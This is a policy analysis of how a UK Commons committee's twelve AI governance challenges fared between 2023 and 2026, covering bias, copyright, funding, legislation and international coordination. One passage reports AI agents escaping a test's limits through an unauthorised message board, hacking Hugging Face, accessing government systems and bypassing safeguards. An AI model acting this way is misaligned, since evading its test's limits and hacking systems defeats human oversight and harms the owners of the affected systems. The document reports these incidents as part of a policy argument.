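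The committee's objection to a global regime is reasonable for many uses of AI. Britain and France can have different rules on recruitment software without much harm to each other. The objection is less reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because strict rules in one country don't protect its people from a model released in another. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries had just agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The committee wanted summits to continue such discussions, but it did not say whether it would also object to a binding agreement on those risks alone.

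On the existential challenge, the committee mentioned but did not adopt a proposal from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had called for a treaty compelling developers to build an off-switch into their software. It said that if the risk became more acute, countries should discuss their response at gatherings such as the AI safety summits. Treaties can take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for clear signs of danger may leave itself too little time to agree one.

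The committee accepted the white paper's view that existential risk is "high impact but low probability", but gave little argument for the low probability. It quoted the expert paper written for Seoul, which had found no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. Disagreement among experts is a reason for uncertainty rather than for a low estimate. Even a low-probability risk could deserve high priority, since a 1% chance of killing all 68 million people in Britain amounts to 680,000 deaths on average.

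The best defence of the committee's position is that it divided the work sensibly. The committee wanted ordinary regulators to concentrate on present harms and the national security services to lead on existential risk, where a broadcasting or energy regulator would have little to contribute. But the security services were to rely on the AI Safety Institute, which had no power to demand access to models. Politico had reported in April that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. The committee asked ministers to say which models the institute had tested, what it found and whether developers made changes as a result. It also asked them to name any company that had refused access.

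### Bias figures, a data bank and payment for copyright

The committee wanted AI developers and deployers to publish statistics on bias, much as large employers in Britain publish their gender pay gaps each year. They would summarise what they had done about bias in their training data and report how much bias remained in the outputs. Outsiders could then follow a company's progress from year to year.

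The law prescribes how to calculate a pay gap, but there are several ways to measure bias. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, and that a screening tool shortlists exactly those 80 people. The tool has made no errors with either sex, so the gap in error rates is zero. But it has shortlisted 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of 20 percentage points. An employer who could choose the measure would report the zero, so the proposal needs a regulator to prescribe the measure for each use. The committee did not say which regulator should do so.

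The national data bank would give start-ups anonymised public data, including data from the NHS and the BBC. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had suggested something similar. The proposal still conflicts with privacy and copyright. Patients can sometimes be identified from their medical records even after their names are removed, and much of the value of a BBC archive is in recognisable people and in work that others may own. The committee asked for "appropriate safeguards" but did not describe any.

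The committee's boldest answer was on copyright. The Intellectual Property Office had brought technology companies, the creative industries and researchers together to write a voluntary code, but they failed to agree. The committee pointed out that developers could keep using protected work without paying while the talks were stalled, which gave them little reason to settle. It wanted the government to impose a settlement if it could not broker one. Developers would pay for past infringements and buy licences for future use, probably through a new authority.

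The courts had not yet decided whether there were past infringements to pay for. If the developers won the pending cases, a new law would be needed to make anyone pay. Whoever ran the licensing scheme would also need to know whose work each model had used. The government had promised to seek more transparency from developers, but the committee did not include disclosure of training data in its own plan.

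### Money for regulators

The committee called the government's £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". It divided the money equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans, about £714,000 each, and compared this share with Microsoft's annual UK turnover. Each share is 0.0085% of that turnover, which was £8.4 billion in the year to June 2023, according to UKTN's *Microsoft UK profits soar as it adds 600 staff amid AI boom* (2024).

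The sum is correct, but the comparison is slanted because the committee divided the public money by 14 and left Microsoft's turnover whole. The full £10 million is still only about 0.12% of that turnover. More importantly, the turnover covers everything Microsoft sells in Britain, while a regulator's costs depend on the work it has to do. At a salary of £70,000, £714,000 would pay about ten specialists for one year. That might be plenty for a small regulator but far too little for Ofcom, which was also taking on online safety. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the committee that the Treasury had held Ofcom's budget cap flat in cash terms for years and that more work on AI would need new money.

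The committee could have estimated the shortfall from better evidence that was becoming available. Ministers had asked the regulators to compare their current capability with what they needed, according to the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI*, and techUK counted 12 plans published on 30 April. The committee did suggest covering the shortfall with a one-off or recurring levy on industry. The Financial Conduct Authority already gets all its funding from fees on the firms it regulates, but a body such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission has no specific industry to charge.

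### From a bill to readiness to legislate

In August 2023 the committee wanted an AI bill within months. In May 2024 it wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing law and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. Clark had already sounded more content in February, when he welcomed the government's plans in the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

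The 2024 recommendations omit the due regard duty, which the committee had treated as the minimum in 2023, and the committee gave no reason for dropping it. The committee was addressing the next government, which could have introduced a bill in its first King's Speech, so the coming dissolution of Parliament does not explain the softer line, even though it made passing a bill that spring impossible.

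The committee asked instead for a way to tell when legislation was needed. The government had said in February that it would legislate on the most capable models if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it had found a targeted remedy, if it lacked confidence in voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. All four conditions depend on ministers' judgement. The committee wanted ministers to explain the criteria further, including whether they would measure a model's performance or the compute used to train it. The next government would then report to Parliament every quarter on whether its criteria had been met. If ministers had published a threshold and a model crossed it, they would find it awkward to tell MPs that they did not plan to legislate.

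The committee suggested no thresholds itself, and the measures it mentioned suit frontier models better than everyday uses. A recruitment tool, for example, can discriminate while using very little compute. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute found in July 2023 that no regulator had clear overall responsibility for AI in recruitment, and that oversight in education and policing was uneven. The next government did not need to wait for a trigger before addressing gaps like these.

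### Weaknesses repaired and a challenge left out

The 2024 answers partly fix the worst fault of the original list, which was that nobody was responsible for anything on it. Each challenge is now assigned to someone, though often only to "the Government" or "sectoral regulators". The answer on bias also includes the beginnings of a measure. Deadlines hardly improved. The only recommendation with a fixed starting date is outside the twelve answers. The committee wanted all public bodies sponsored by government departments to disclose their algorithms on a standard form from 1 January 2025.

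The committee ranked present harms ahead of existential risk, but it did not rank the other challenges or work through the conflicts between them. For example, someone who sues over a harmful decision usually has to show what caused the harm, which is harder if nobody can explain the model behind it. The committee accepted unexplainable models under one heading and proposed guidance on existing liability law under another, without connecting the two.

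The committee also added nothing to its list, although it had found an obvious candidate in AI's use of energy and water. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated that 10 to 50 queries to GPT-3, by then an old model, could use half a litre of water. Microsoft's carbon emissions had risen by 29.1% since 2020, which the company attributed to building data centres. The public supercomputers that the committee wanted to open up to researchers and start-ups also need electricity. The committee made no recommendation on energy or water, and concluded only that the original twelve challenges still applied.

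## What happened to the twelve challenges after the 2024 election

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and on 10 January 2025 its ministers replied to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, more than seven months after its publication. The committee published the reply as HC 591. Whittaker reports in *Governance of AI* that ministers responded to each of the committee's 62 recommendations.

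The committee had asked the next government to be ready to legislate, and ministers went further by saying they would. They promised to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, to consult shortly on "highly targeted" rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems. For everything else they kept their predecessors' approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. A new Regulatory Innovation Office would help those regulators update their rules.

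Ministers were less forthcoming about the committee's request for details of the institute's work, including any models the institute had been unable to access. The government replied that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. It also gave the committee only part of what it wanted on public bodies' algorithms. Central departments and about 85 other bodies were adopting the standard disclosure form, but the government only recommended it for the wider public sector.

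The government's reply on the twelve challenges mostly listed work under way, as the November 2023 reply had. Ministers pointed to Ofcom's work on false information, the Competition and Markets Authority's powers over digital markets, and studies of AI and jobs by various bodies. Whittaker also mentions a consultation on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool for businesses. Neither law firm reports a decision on the committee's bolder ideas, such as published bias figures or a levy to fund regulators.

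The promised law also differed from the bill Clark had wanted in 2023. Clark's bill would have placed a duty on the regulators that deal with everyday uses of AI, while Labour's would bind a handful of developers. Labour's version would have done little for someone turned down for a job by a biased screening tool.

### The missing AI bill

Labour had made the promise in its manifesto and repeated it in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports suggesting that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body. It warned that the bill would be hard to draft because experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how to evaluate future systems. Five days after HC 591, the minister Feryal Clark repeated the promise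 in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. It did not appear then, and no bill followed. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but hesitating over AI safety. The peer said they were hesitating because Britain feared impeding growth.

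On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for "a dedicated AI Bill" and a new regulator. It argued in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law was patchy, that nobody coordinated the regulators, and that large developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a fault.

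Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the bill would place heavier obligations on riskier systems. Those posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The bill would ban AI that infers people's emotions. It would also go well beyond anything Clark's committee proposed by banning very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including systems that could escape human control.

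The government had until 14 November to reply. It replied on 20 November, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and ministers again emphasised the role of existing regulators. Campaigners complained in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, that the government had not replied, but they probably wrote the letter before 20 November.

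On 30 November, the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs, asked Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, about an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further, Business Quarter reports. He hopes they will agree at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. The government has no timetable for a bill.

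Burnham's order makes some sense for the most powerful models, because American and Chinese companies develop most of them and British law has limited reach over what those companies do at home. It makes much less sense for the harms the human rights committee described, such as software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. British employers and public bodies use such tools in Britain, and Parliament could regulate that use without waiting for the G20.

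In August 2023 Clark's committee warned that a new law was unlikely before late 2025 if the government missed that autumn's session of Parliament. UKAuthority's *Commons committee sets 12 challenges for AI governance* reported the warning. The warning was correct, but the committee underestimated the delay, and there was still no bill by December 2026. The committee also expected the electoral timetable to be the obstacle, but that explains the delay only until July 2024. After that, a government with a large majority and a manifesto promise had more than two years to act. If Burnham waits for the summit, four years will have passed since the King's Speech that disappointed Clark.

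The committee had also worried that the EU's AI Act would become the standard while Britain waited. The human rights committee's report shows some sign of this. In it, the committee recommends the Act as a useful starting point for the duties a British bill would impose.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to an AI law now before Parliament. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons on 12 October that the government was considering changes to cover loss of control as well, such as the reporting of near misses (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Burnham admitted that the bill does not fully deal with AI's wider problems. Cybercrime is one of the subjects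 that the twelve challenges leave out.

### Deepfakes, copyright, supercomputers and the G20

On **misrepresentation**, the committee supported an amendment on sexual deepfakes in 2024, which fell when Parliament dissolved. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Sharing such images was already a crime under the Online Safety Act.

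Victims still find it hard to get compensation or a quick remedy. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs the charity Glitch, gave evidence about this in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Another committee had proposed opening the criminal compensation scheme to victims of online sexual offences and creating a fast, cheap civil process like British Columbia's. The government rejected both ideas and said the Online Safety Act already served the purpose of the second. lasade-anderson replied that this route is costly and difficult for an individual to use.

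In his October 2026 statement, Narayan named deepfake fraud and nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, among the risks people face. He announced measures on cyber defence, the testing of advanced models and incidents involving AI agents, but none on deepfakes.

In late 2024 the government consulted on a new **copyright** exception that would let developers train on protected work unless the owner opted out, reviving much of an idea that its predecessors had dropped in February 2023. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected it, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The dispute led Parliament to require a progress report from ministers, which they delivered on 18 March 2026.

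By then the government no longer preferred the opt-out. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, called it unworkable and unfair to individual rightsholders in Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). She had a point, since an illustrator would have to track developers worldwide to refuse them. The government set out its official position on 15 May 2026 in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). It has no current plans to change copyright law, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*.

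Keeley sees a licensing market emerging, which may eventually give the creative industries some of what Clark's committee wanted. But the committee had asked the government to impose a settlement if talks failed. Ministers have dropped their own proposal without imposing a replacement, so developers still have little reason to settle.

On **access to compute**, the government first cut spending and then restored much of it. In August 2024 it shelved an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of public computers for AI research. It said the previous government had not set aside the money. In January 2025, three days after HC 591, it responded to an adviser's proposals in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), accepting a target of expanding the research resource at least twentyfold by 2030. In its June 2025 Spending Review, the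 Treasury promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

This is one of the few challenges among the twelve to have a numerical target and a date. The target covers only capacity, though. Shadbolt worried in 2023 that university researchers would fall behind the companies, and a machine twenty times larger helps them only if they can get time on it. The committee had asked for published terms of access for that reason.

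**International coordination** has moved furthest up the government's agenda. Burnham announced in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims:

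- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) will publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Until then, the compact is a set of aims that few governments would publicly oppose. Checking compliance will be the hard part, as Clark's committee recognised in 2023. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt but argues that it needs both the US and China.

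The compact is a clear change from May 2024, when the committee doubted that a global regime was realistic or desirable. It is narrower than a regime for all AI, though, and the committee's doubts were weakest for the severe risks that Burnham has in mind. Britain has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. It could do so without American or Chinese consent, and the human rights committee wants an AI bill to give the convention full effect.

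### Self-improvement and the existential challenge

The interim report's list rested partly on the committee's view in 2023 that people should not see AI as producing "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Whether any machine is sentient is still disputed, but a system does not need to be sentient to improve itself or make independent decisions, and the evidence on both has changed.

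The best evidence on self-improvement comes from a letter that the AI Security Institute sent to Burnham in November 2026. He read part of it to the Liaison Committee, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. Burnham added that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months.

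The institute said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without humans.

Outsiders cannot see all the evidence on how AI companies use AI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of what an evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the Prime Minister's principles. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

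The case against the committee's wording is stronger on independent decisions. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports in general terms that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards that year.

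The committee was describing the AI of 2023 and trying to calm exaggerated fears, and its description was reasonable for the chatbots of that summer. Its mistake was to build that description into advice on rules that would take years to write, even though some of its own witnesses had warned about systems that people could not control.

The committee also treated existential risk as a secondary concern, to be watched while regulators dealt with present harms. The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument for waiting, but they do not show that this risk is high. Hacking a platform that hosts AI models falls far short of killing large numbers of people. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI's abilities could outgrow "the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed its uncertainty.

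The committee said in 2024 that governments should discuss the risk at international summits if it became more acute, and Burnham is now doing almost exactly that. His summit is almost a year away, and if AI research continues to accelerate, the models that governments discuss there may be far more capable than those that prompted the meeting.

The committee's proposed division of labour has also proved a worse idea over time because it wanted the security services to rely on the institute's tests, and the institute still depends on companies' goodwill. Narayan told MPs that officials had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, but a national security system that depends on such negotiations is fragile.

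Present harms are still just as important. The human rights committee heard about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, and about profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners. A government can work on these harms and on loss of control at the same time, because different officials would do most of the work.

### Newer lists in Parliament

There is no evidence that Parliament has used the twelve challenges as a framework since the government's January 2025 reply. The reply is the latest item listed under reports on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's page for the inquiry, and the committee lists no follow-up.

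Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who now chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 about the OpenAI agents. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also wrote about Matt Clifford, the government's representative at Bletchley Park, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. She did not mention the twelve challenges, none of which would have prompted a question about conflicts of interest.

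The committee is also less able to pursue the list than it was. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divide its work among three other departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The committee became the Science and Technology Committee, and its formal remit shrank to the Government Office for Science, as Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explains. It can still write to ministers about AI, but the department that twice replied to it about the twelve challenges no longer exists.

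Other committees have organised the subject differently. The human rights committee acknowledged the science committee's earlier work but concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. These cover much of what Clark's committee discussed under bias, privacy, the black box and liability.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew up a new list of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety in a report published on 18 November. They include the lack of a legal right for the government to examine a model, compulsory incident reporting, a power to halt a model's use, and enough protection for whistleblowers. Only two have a direct counterpart among the twelve challenges. The gap on liability and redress matches the liability challenge, and the gap on irreversible release covers the most dangerous part of the open-source challenge, the publication of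 powerful models' weights. Most of the others give detail on matters that the existential challenge left vague.

MPs can judge the government more easily against the ten gaps than against the twelve challenges. They can check whether the law requires developers to report incidents, but nobody can say when a government has finished addressing bias. Byrne's committee gained that precision by choosing a narrower subject. Its ten gaps do not include biased recruitment tools, songwriters' fees or university researchers' access to supercomputers. However, the report is the first of a planned series, and the committee has separately taken evidence on AI and the workforce.
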